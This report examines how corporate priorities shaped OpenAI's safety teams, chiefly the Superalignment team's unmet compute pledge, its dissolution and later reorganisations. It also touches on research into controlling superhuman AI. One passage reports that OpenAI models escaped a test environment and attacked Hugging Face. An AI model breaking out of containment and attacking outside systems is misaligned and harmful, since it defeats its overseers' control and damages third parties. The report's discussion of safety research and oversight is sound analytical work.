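# How corporate strategy shifts affect the internal safety teams of frontier AI companies

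## What an internal safety team is and what it depends on

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An internal safety team is a group of employees who study, test for or reduce the risks of their own company's systems. Much of the research on making advanced AI safe happens in these teams, partly because outsiders seldom get to work on the newest models.

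The teams are also small parts of large businesses. The executives who decide when to launch a product, where to cut costs and when to go public also decide how many chips and people a safety team gets and whom it reports to. When those executives change the company's priorities (a strategy shift), the safety team's work can change too, even if the team disagrees.

### Four kinds of team

The word "safety" covers jobs that have little in common. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed new protections for teenagers a few entries away from a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

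Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The best-known team doing this work was OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company launched in July 2023, publicly promising it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team studied how people could control a system more intelligent than themselves. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) describes experiments the team published in December 2023, in which a weaker model, standing in for humans, controlled a stronger one. Work like this may take years to pay off, and some of it never goes into a product.

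Testing for catastrophic capabilities has shorter deadlines, because a new model needs testing before it is released. Testers try to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or speed up the development of its own successors. At OpenAI this was the job of the Preparedness team, which also designed ways to contain the dangers it found, according to the technology news site TNW in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Companies use such results in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them.

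Other teams mostly give advice. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which the company dissolved in 2024, advised on how prepared OpenAI and the outside world were for artificial general intelligence, a single system as capable as a person. Product safety staff work on the safety of products customers use today. OpenAI's safety systems team, for instance, builds the guardrails that stop a chatbot from giving certain answers.

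Real teams span these categories. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* records a description of OpenAI's safety groups by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of the company's board. He gave it during Musk's legal fight with Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Kolter said that the safety systems team does evaluations as well as guardrails, and that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. That total doesn't show how people are divided among the kinds of safety work. A company could move twenty people from alignment research to investigating abusive accounts and still report the same total. It could also close an advisory team without changing its weapons testing. News that a company has reorganised one kind of safety work is therefore weak evidence about the other kinds.

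### What a team needs from its employer

Most research teams need compute above all, meaning access to the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. To test an idea, an alignment researcher usually has to train a model or run one many thousands of times. Chips are scarce even at the richest companies. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that every team at OpenAI has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have, and that the company's most intense internal conversations are about who gets it. Safety teams have to compete for compute with colleagues whose results show up in revenue.

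A safety team also needs staff who stay long enough to finish their work. Reassigning researchers can do as much damage as dismissing them, since those who move to a product group stop doing safety research even though they still work for the company.

A safety team also needs an executive sponsor to speak for it when the company sets budgets and priorities. The sponsor must be senior enough to take part in those decisions and to have their objections taken seriously. Because the sponsor is one person, a team can lose its backing through a resignation or a boardroom dispute unrelated to the quality of its work.

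A safety team's reporting line, the chain of managers above it, determines who weighs its findings against a launch date. It can also affect which models the team can work with and how early. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI decided in July 2026 to put one executive in charge of both research and safety teams. Being closer to the researchers should give a safety team earlier access to models, but it also makes the same manager responsible for both speed and caution.

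Access matters to an internal safety team because much of the material it works with never leaves the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it would give outside assessors some of the resources its own researchers use: model checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in its training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible. The career-advice essay *Should you work at a frontier AI company* lists access as a reason to take such a job, since employees may work with systems far more advanced than any that outsiders have. A safety team loses much of that advantage if it first sees a model a week before launch.

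Finally, a safety team depends on its authority over what it studies, what it publishes and what it can stop. A team may have one of these without the others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release, and names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company was holding back. Decisions under this process "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The word "may" leaves open how many decisions reach these bodies, and the power to review a decision is different from a researcher's power to halt a training run.

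OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 after investigating what they had shared with an outsider. The company told the Wall Street Journal that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The three dispute this and say nobody told them in writing what information they had mishandled, according to the Journal's reporting in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Whichever account is right, the employer decided what its safety staff could tell other safety researchers.

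The importance of each of these needs depends on the kind of team. Advisers need very little compute, but they can't do their job unless at least one executive listens to them. Alignment researchers can work for a while without anyone listening, but for hardly a week without compute.

### Why a company pays for safety work

In October 2026, Anthropic gave an unusually full public answer to this question in its Form S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells stock to the public. Lawyers write such documents largely to protect the company from later lawsuits. The filing is good evidence of what Anthropic thinks could hurt it but doesn't reliably show how much it spends on prevention.

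Some leaders believe that the technology could be catastrophic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and his company told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A belief that strong can survive poor financial results, but it belongs to particular people, who can leave or change their minds. It also doesn't determine how they will act. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* takes seriously the possibility that a responsible company at the frontier could be crucial to preventing a disaster. A leader who thinks so has a reason to fund safety research, but also a reason to devote additional chips to staying at the frontier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), complained that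 the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the belief may have faded, or Anthropic may just have judged that investors would react badly to it, and a prospectus isn't enough to establish which.

Safety work also helps a company hire. In a filing covered by the Greek business site newmoney in *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic's founders present their devotion to the company's mission as a competitive advantage that attracts talented people. The company also says in the filing that competitive pressure, the departure of senior people and its own very fast growth could cause it to drift from that mission, which it lists as a risk to the culture it credits for its success. The hiring motive for safety work is strongest while the company is competing for researchers who care about safety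 and could easily work elsewhere. It should fade as hiring turns towards sales and data centres.

Then there is the product. A model that does what the customer asked, and doesn't delete the customer's files on the way, is easier to sell. This pays for part of the field and leaves the rest. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, went through what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered what incentive the companies had to pursue each approach. They picked out three with few or no papers and little prospect of a stronger incentive:

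- "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour
- multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks when AI systems interact
- safety by design, for example systems that come with a formal proof that they will behave in certain ways

That was in 2024, and a company's incentives can change. In July 2026, OpenAI models working together broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI very likely no longer sees multi-agent safety as somebody else's problem. Incentives for safety work can also weaken. OpenAI has shut down its video app, Sora, which left any safety work that served only Sora without a product to use it.

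Protecting its reputation also gives a company a financial reason to spend on safety. Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It added that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a backlash against the whole industry, in a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The second warning somewhat weakens the reason to spend. If Anthropic would lose customers over a rival's accident anyway, then it can't prevent some of the harm it fears, and some of the benefit of its own caution goes to its rivals.

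The remaining reason is legal. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A board could meet this duty with either a large safety budget or a modest one. Lawsuits are a more concrete pressure. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that Anthropic acknowledged that people harmed by its models could sue, and ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Legal pressure probably depends less on an executive's mood than the other motives do, though courts and legislatures also change course. But a company can answer much of this pressure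 with compliance staff and documentation, which do little for research on systems that don't exist yet.

### Exposure, and what "shut down" can mean

A team's exposure is how far a strategy shift outside its control can interrupt, shrink, redirect or enlarge its work. Because exposure includes enlargement, a highly exposed team can be doing very well for the moment. For example, OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and alignment requirements since the Hugging Face attack, and a change like that creates work for safety staff who did not choose its timing.

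When a headline announces that a company has shut down a safety team, any of four things may have happened, alone or together.

The team's name may have disappeared, which an internal announcement, an organisation chart or a spokesperson's statement would show. This is the easiest of the four to establish and the least informative.

Members of the safety team may have left. Confirming this requires names and dates, and a way to distinguish people who quit or lost their jobs from those who moved elsewhere in the same company.

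Records of compute and headcount from before and after a strategy shift would show whether a safety team's resources fell. The figures should preferably be shares of the company's totals, because a team's chips can double while the company's grow tenfold. Outsiders almost never see these records, so claims about resources usually rest on what current or former staff tell reporters, often anonymously.

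Abandoned projects would suggest that a safety team's work has stopped, as would tests that no longer appear in the reports companies issue with new models. Published papers are a poor indicator, because they can come out long after a team has gone, and a gap may only mean that the company is keeping the work secret. The people who did the work are the best source, though those who left angry are more likely to talk.

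Coverage of OpenAI's Preparedness team in August 2026 conflicted on whether the team had been disbanded and whether staff had lost their jobs. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson replied, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Two other articles drew on the Financial Times report. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* referred to "staff cuts", while TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

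The two sides disagree about the name. Neither outlet identified anyone who had been laid off or gave a figure for resources, and the work continued under senior staff in other teams. TNW worried that no single team now had the whole picture. That doesn't fit neatly into any of the four outcomes, because work can continue but get worse.

Kolter said that other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness, two teams that had closed earlier. "Some" could mean most of that research or very little of it.

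### How a research budget is set

A strategy shift can affect a safety team through its compute budget, without any announcement. Company leaders periodically estimate how much compute they will have and divide it. They allocate some to running existing products for customers and some to training the next large model, and research groups compete for the rest. Team leads say what they need, senior executives approve an amount, and the team plans its experiments to fit. Kahn reported that OpenAI reassessed its compute allocations every quarter in 2024.

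Researchers come up with new ideas between quarterly rounds, so companies need some way to handle requests made in the meantime. OpenAI researchers could ask for "flex" compute, capacity beyond the budgeted amount for new projects. Kahn's unnamed sources said that the chief technology officer was among the executives who decided on the Superalignment team's requests. Executives at that level weigh a safety experiment against the company's other current priorities.

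If a company allocates compute every quarter, a four-year promise of compute has to be honored in sixteen separate rounds, and the executives at the last one may not be the people who made the promise. A safety team can lose compute even if nobody decides against safety, because a launch may need more chips than planned and take the spare capacity the team needed for its next experiment. After an accident, executives who want more safety work can raise the team's allocation at the next round or grant its requests before then.

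## Computing power and executive backing at OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people. At the time, developers aligned their models largely by training them towards the answers people preferred. OpenAI expected this method to fail on superintelligence because people can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). It thought such systems could arrive within the decade and gave itself four years to find a better method.

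The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, who was a cofounder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a board member, and Jan Leike, who had been running the company's alignment research. Leike said most of his old team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). A setback for Superalignment would therefore also affect most of OpenAI's existing alignment researchers.

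The research plan needed a lot of compute because machines would do much of the research. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a very large scale to work out how to align its more capable successors. To train this system, the team planned to use AI to help people evaluate other AI. The team would then search the system automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

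### What the team received

Kahn reported in May 2024 that the Superalignment team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that its quarterly budget gave it far less than the promised share and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra "flex" compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. McGrew, chief technology officer Mira Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

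One of these people added that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. That must have weakened the team's case at budget meetings, because it couldn't say how much computing power the company owed it, whereas a product group can usually estimate how many chips a launch will need.

In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Tech Brew's summary, it reported that the team got around 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. In the passage itself, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on the team or closely with it gave the 1% to 2% figure, but only one researcher said that most of the team's compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

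If that researcher was right, the percentage may overstate the team's computing power. For example, if an old chip did a third of the work of a new one, 2% of the chips would do less than 1% of the work.

The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for activities that made money. OpenAI disputes this. The quoted passage contains no denial of the 1% to 2% figure.

Farrow and Marantz also reported that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The conversation was private, and the excerpt includes no response from Murati. If the account is accurate, OpenAI never had a funded plan to abandon when its priorities shifted. Leike told the magazine that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI could get that benefit as soon as it announced the pledge, but the chips had to come out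 of later budgets.

The evidence for a large shortfall is fairly good, but it comes from a small group of people. The team had about 25 members at the end, so some of Kahn's sources may also have spoken to the New Yorker. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their OpenAI shares, and OpenAI's exit agreements then barred departing staff from criticising the company. Leike complained about compute under his own name. OpenAI has the records that would settle the question, but it doesn't offer its own figure in either account.

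Even a small share of OpenAI's compute was worth a lot of money. Farrow and Marantz valued the pledged 20% at potentially more than a billion dollars. At that rate, 1% to 2% would be worth $50 million to $100 million, a huge sum for a university group. The team still had less compute than it had planned for and than OpenAI had promised.

### What 20% could have meant

The source who told Kahn about the missing metrics gave examples of what the team thought the promise might mean: 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

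How much these readings differ depends on how fast OpenAI's computing capacity grows, since the pledge covered only compute secured "to date". The table below uses illustrative figures, not OpenAI's real ones. It sets the company's capacity in July 2023 at 100 units, where a unit is 1% of that capacity running for a year, and assumes that total capacity then grows 2.5-fold each year. The percentages are shares of the company's total capacity in each year.

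| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company capacity, in units | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,562.5 | 2,537.5 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 20 |
| 1, 1, 1, then 17 units | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 20 |

A share of 1% to 2% in the first year would be a tenth or less of the promised 20 units a year. It would also break the promise of 5 units a year, but it would satisfy the back-loaded version, under which OpenAI owed the team only one unit that year.

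The New Yorker excerpt doesn't give a date for the 1% to 2%, so the figure can't show whether OpenAI kept a promise tied to July 2023. The missing date also makes the result for 5 units a year less certain than it looks. If the figure describes the spring of 2024, when the illustrative company would have been approaching 250 units, 2% comes to nearly 5 units. By the fourth year, 1% to 2% of the company's capacity would be 16 to 31 units, which could meet even the promise of 20 units a year.

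Many people took the pledge to mean 20% of whatever compute OpenAI had at any given time. In the illustration, that would be about 508 units over four years, some 25 times as much as the 5-unit reading. The words "secured to date" count against this interpretation, but they are ambiguous, because a company might say it has secured chips that it has ordered but not yet received.

The announcement was also unclear about who would get the compute. In the opening lines, OpenAI introduces the team and dedicates the 20% "to this effort". Further down, it dedicates the compute to solving superintelligence alignment and calls the team its main research bet on that problem, but expects many other teams to contribute.

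In July 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI asking whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute was going to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20% of its compute for safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Since his answer amounted to a yes, the question about the actual percentage didn't strictly apply, and Bloomberg reported no figure.

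Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on 1 August that the company was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% of its computing power to safety efforts "across the entire company". NDTV reproduced the post in *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*.

Altman's wording was broader than OpenAI's announcement the previous July, which promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and described the new team's work as an addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. Under Altman's wording, the company could count the compute it used to stop ChatGPT from giving abusive answers, and so keep its promise without giving the Superalignment team any. OpenAI had disbanded the team more than two months before he posted.

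A pledge that the team could check would have stated how much computing capacity OpenAI had on 5 July 2023, measured in hours on a named type of chip, and whether that included chips still on order. It would also have named the teams whose use counted toward the pledge and set an amount for each quarter. In the illustration, OpenAI could have promised the Superalignment team 1.25 units every quarter on chips as good as those its other researchers used, with any shortfall carried into the next quarter. Leike could then have shown a breach within months.

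OpenAI had a plausible reason not to publish such detail, since its rivals would have liked to know how many chips it had. It could have kept the numbers private and had someone outside research management report to the board on whether the team was receiving its allotted computing time.

The four years run until July 2027. If the promise let OpenAI provide most of the compute late in that period, the company could have given the team 1% of its compute, then disbanded it, without breaking the promise.

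### Sutskever's fall and the team's standing

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. Sutskever voted for the dismissal, and the board chose him to tell Altman. According to thezvi's account of the New Yorker investigation, he had also collected about seventy pages of Slack messages to show his fellow directors why Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shouldn't be running the company. Most of this was unrelated to the Superalignment team's research, but it left Sutskever, the team's most powerful supporter, openly opposed to the chief executive.

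The staff rebelled, Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the firing, and Altman returned. Sutskever and several other directors then left the board. Sutskever never returned to work but remained formally employed until May 2024. According to some reports, he led the team remotely during those months, but Kahn's sources said that he had no access to the team's work and played no part in directing it.

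Kahn's sources also said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to secure compute for it. Yet Leike's farewell post, reproduced in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* (2024), listed "executive" among the positions he was leaving. If the sources are right, an executive title wasn't enough to secure compute, and the team had depended on one cofounder's personal standing.

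Five of the sources told Kahn that the team's trouble getting compute worsened after the board crisis. One disagreed and said the problem had existed from the beginning. The sources disagree about the cause of the shortage but agree that there was one. It could also have started early and then worsened.

The lone dissenter matters more than a count of five to one suggests. Sutskever remained in good standing for only a little over four months after the announcement, enough for one or two quarterly budgets. If the team was already short of compute then, even a sponsor who was a cofounder and board member had not secured the pledged amount. Murati reportedly said the commitment had never been realistic, which supports this reading. In that case, when the team lost Sutskever, it lost its best chance of correcting an allocation that was too low from the start.

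Kahn's sources said that with Sutskever absent, nobody who remained could argue successfully for the team's compute. Nobody in the article makes the stronger accusation that executives were punishing the team for his vote. The team's allocations before and after November, along with a list of refused requests, would show how much difference Sutskever's absence made.

The crisis also affected safety staff who needed little computing power. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, said that the loss of three directors focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "sealed the deal" for him. He had been uneasy before the crisis, and he acknowledged that he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes. But even without knowing why the directors left, an employee deciding whether to stay could conclude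 that safety concerns would carry less weight on the new board.

### The weak-to-strong experiments

The team published its best-known research in December 2023, a month after the crisis. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had no superhuman system to experiment on, so they used a large model in its place and a small model in place of its human supervisors. The experiment went as follows:

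1. They trained the small model to do a task using correct answers, then had it label new examples. Because it was a weak model, some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained the large model on those imperfect labels.
3. They separately trained the large model on correct answers, which showed how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated the "performance gap recovered", which is the share of the difference between the small model and the well-supervised large model that survives bad supervision:

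(large model trained on weak labels − small model) ÷ (large model trained on correct answers − small model)

In an invented example, the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on correct answers scores 90%, and the large model trained on the small model's labels scores 75%. Training on those labels has recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the result is 50%. A result of zero would mean that the large model did no better than its supervisor.

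The large model nearly always did better than the small model that supervised it. It would have been reasonable to expect no improvement, since the training encourages the large model to copy the small one, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already knows a good deal about the task from its original training, so the small model's labels only have to draw that knowledge out.

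The share of the gap that the large model recovered depended heavily on the task. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model about as capable as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Recovery rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to also reinforce GPT-4's confidence in its own answers, even where those answers contradicted the labels.

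On chess puzzles, the large model recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors. The team got better results by using models of intermediate size, each supervising the next. This method helped only slightly on the language tasks.

The weakest results came from reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of several answers a person would prefer. The large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This task is the closest in the paper to how OpenAI aligned ChatGPT, because developers use reward models to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that existing methods would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research, and described their improvements as proofs of concept.

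The team also explained how its experiment might be easier than the real problem. A future system may be very good at predicting what a human would say, including mistakes, while GPT-4 may have had little practice at imitating a small model's errors. GPT-4's training text, written by people, also included human-level work on these tasks, but no one can supply examples of superhuman work in the same way. The team measured accuracy on tasks, which is narrower than the control Kahn described.

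The paper also gives some idea of what a team can do with little compute. The method works with any pair of models and needs no human participants, so it is quick to repeat. For the published results, the team had to train GPT-4 and its smaller relatives further, which few people outside OpenAI could have done, but this takes far less compute than making a new model. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. The paper is consistent with that, since it addresses a part of the plan that was feasible with the compute the team had and is far from producing an automated alignment researcher.

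### The dissolution in May 2024

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving. Leike resigned the same week with a post that read only "I resigned", which Popular Science dates to 15 May. His last day was 16 May, and on 17 May he published a long thread explaining why he had left. Some reports, including Kahn's, treat the resignation and the thread as one event, which makes it look as if Leike resigned on the day the press learned that OpenAI had dissolved his team.

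Leike wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this research. He said that over the previous few months his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes struggling for compute, and that crucial work was getting harder to do. He also said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time".

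After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. It put its cofounder John Schulman in charge of research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024).

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported that OpenAI had "effectively dissolved" the Superalignment team after its two leaders left. But OpenAI presented the change as integration that would spread the team's work across its research groups. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said this integration had begun "weeks ago".

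That detail bears on whether OpenAI broke up the team because Sutskever and Leike had resigned. If the integration really began weeks earlier, their resignations can't have started it, and Leike may have left partly because he could see his team being broken up. The team's members apparently learned of the integration only after he had left. This doesn't disprove OpenAI's account, because managers can begin a reorganisation before announcing it to everyone affected. A dated internal plan, or testimony from team members about whether their managers or projects changed in April, would help establish when the integration began.

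If OpenAI's account is right, the company began dismantling its most prominent safety team within about ten months of launching it, while both of the team's leaders still worked there. This makes the change sound more orderly, but it doesn't obviously make the company look more committed. Whichever order is right, the disagreements and compute shortage that Leike described came before both the resignations and the announcement.

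Altman first agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do". The next day Brockman posted a longer reply signed by both men. They said that OpenAI was willing to delay a release over safety concerns, and they called for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would emphasize testing the models it was developing much more than theoretical work on making future models safe. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* describes the statement as vague. Neither Kahn nor Axios reports that the statement addressed the complaint about compute.

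If Kahn's interpretation is correct, the reply described a strategy shift within safety work itself, towards research that pays off sooner.

There is a real argument for integrating safety researchers into other teams, which can give them earlier access to models. OpenAI learned things by testing its models that it couldn't have worked out in advance. Critics of integration told Axios that a dedicated team is the best way to make sure safety work gets resources and a voice in decisions. But Superalignment was a dedicated team with a public promise of compute and a cofounder at its head, and by most accounts it still didn't get the resources. Being separate did make the shortfall visible, because it would have been hard to work out whether 25 researchers scattered among other groups were getting their 20%.

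Some commentators read the team's dissolution as evidence that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) considered whether the team might have become unnecessary, with its leaders clinging to an obsolete division. He rejected this explanation because, in his view, Sutskever and Leike were outstanding engineers who could have moved to well-paid, prestigious work on making AI more capable. Instead, they gave up one of the best positions in the world for working on a problem they considered vital, so he inferred that OpenAI had stopped supporting that work.

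This explanation is persuasive for Leike, who gave that reason himself, but much less so for Sutskever. He had tried to remove the chief executive and had been away from work for six months, so his departure needs no further explanation. He also said in his farewell post that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

Salib also considered whether OpenAI's leaders had sincerely come to believe the danger was smaller, and The Decoder raised a similar question. He argued that ten months was too short a time to justify disbanding the team, particularly when the company's own safety experts still thought the danger was serious. His argument is a criticism of OpenAI's judgement and doesn't show that its leaders were insincere. It is unclear from the public evidence whether OpenAI changed its mind about the risk or found the work too expensive.

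### Who stayed and who left

Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that some of the people who stayed at OpenAI after the dissolution had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. He estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. He thought those who left had been "individually giving up", without coordinating.

The group of 30 that Kokotajlo described was larger than the Superalignment team, and he had left OpenAI four months earlier. The article doesn't explain how he counted or say how many people had left other parts of the company over the same period. If many other OpenAI researchers were also leaving for new jobs, the loss of nearly half the group would tell us less about safety in particular. An OpenAI spokesperson neither accepted nor disputed his figures, but said that the company was proud of its record of "providing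 the most capable and safest AI systems" and that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who had all worked on the weak-to-strong paper, were among those who had left. Counting Sutskever and Leike, at least five of the paper's twelve authors left within nine months of its publication. Schulman had also left, so the research OpenAI had assigned to him in May needed another leader by August.

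In April 2026, Altman explained the departures of safety researchers by telling the New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't really fit with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The remark is flippant, but it accounts for Kokotajlo's departure, which the shortage of chips does not. He worked on governance, which needs hardly any compute, and left because he had lost trust in the company's leaders.

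## Splitting and merging safety teams at OpenAI from 2024 to 2026

Superalignment was the first of several safety teams that OpenAI closed or reorganized. The company had disbanded two more by February 2026. That July it moved its safety staff under its research management, and by August it was disputing press reports that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. Most of the affected staff seem to have been able to move to other jobs at OpenAI, so the number of closed teams doesn't show how much safety work the company lost.

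### AGI Readiness, October 2024

Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, OpenAI's advisory team on preparing for AGI. On 23 October 2024 he announced that he was leaving after more than six years and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the team's economists went to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The remaining members were to join other teams, but Brundage didn't specify which ones, and it is unclear how many people this involved.

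The team hadn't finished its job. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier AI company was ready for AGI, and he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree. He wanted fewer constraints on his work and thought people often dismissed warnings about AI from inside the industry as hype.

Brundage's responsibilities had been shrinking for some time. He had once worked on methods of safety testing and on the governance of existing AI, but by the end he dealt only with a possible superhuman AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI had hired people with political experience to run much of its policy work, including Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official, and Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative. Meyer speculated that losing the economists to Chatterji, after losing some near-term policy research to Makanju and Lehane, may have finally led Brundage to leave. Brundage didn't immediately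 respond to Meyer's request for comment.

If the guess is right, OpenAI was building up its policy staff while the people who thought about the most drastic risks lost ground. An advisory team can easily shrink this way, because a company that deals with more governments every year needs people who can talk to them, while advice about AGI has no such obvious immediate use.

OpenAI offered Brundage funding, compute credits and early access to models for his work outside the company. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the offers might compromise his independence or appear to. OpenAI evidently still saw some value in the work, although it no longer had a team doing it.

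### Rosie Campbell's testimony

In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the AGI Readiness team, described its end to a jury. Elon Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he cofounded. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the company's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders.

According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell testified that OpenAI gave team members the chance to find other jobs in the company. She saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that kind of work.

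Campbell also said that the company had become less focused on research and more on products while she worked there. She worried that the directors who joined after the November 2023 board crisis lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. These are one employee's firsthand impressions.

According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to disband both AGI Readiness and Superalignment, but the company had already disbanded Superalignment that May. The mistake could be hers or the reporter's, and it doesn't undermine what she said about her own job search.

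Under cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, like the compute OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She acknowledged that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The question was central to OpenAI's defence. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman argued on the stand that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

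Campbell's answer is reasonable for work like hers, which was about policy and the risk that a few companies would control too much AI capability. It is less convincing for alignment research, because the Superalignment team complained of having too few chips, and OpenAI depended on commercial deals to get chips.

Zico Kolter, by contrast, told the jury it had not been his experience that the company put profit ahead of safety, and he listed the groups in which its safety staff worked, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Neither witness was neutral, since Kolter sits on OpenAI's board and Campbell had left over the closure. But their accounts don't conflict on the facts, because his figure of about 200 safety staff doesn't show how much of her team's work continued.

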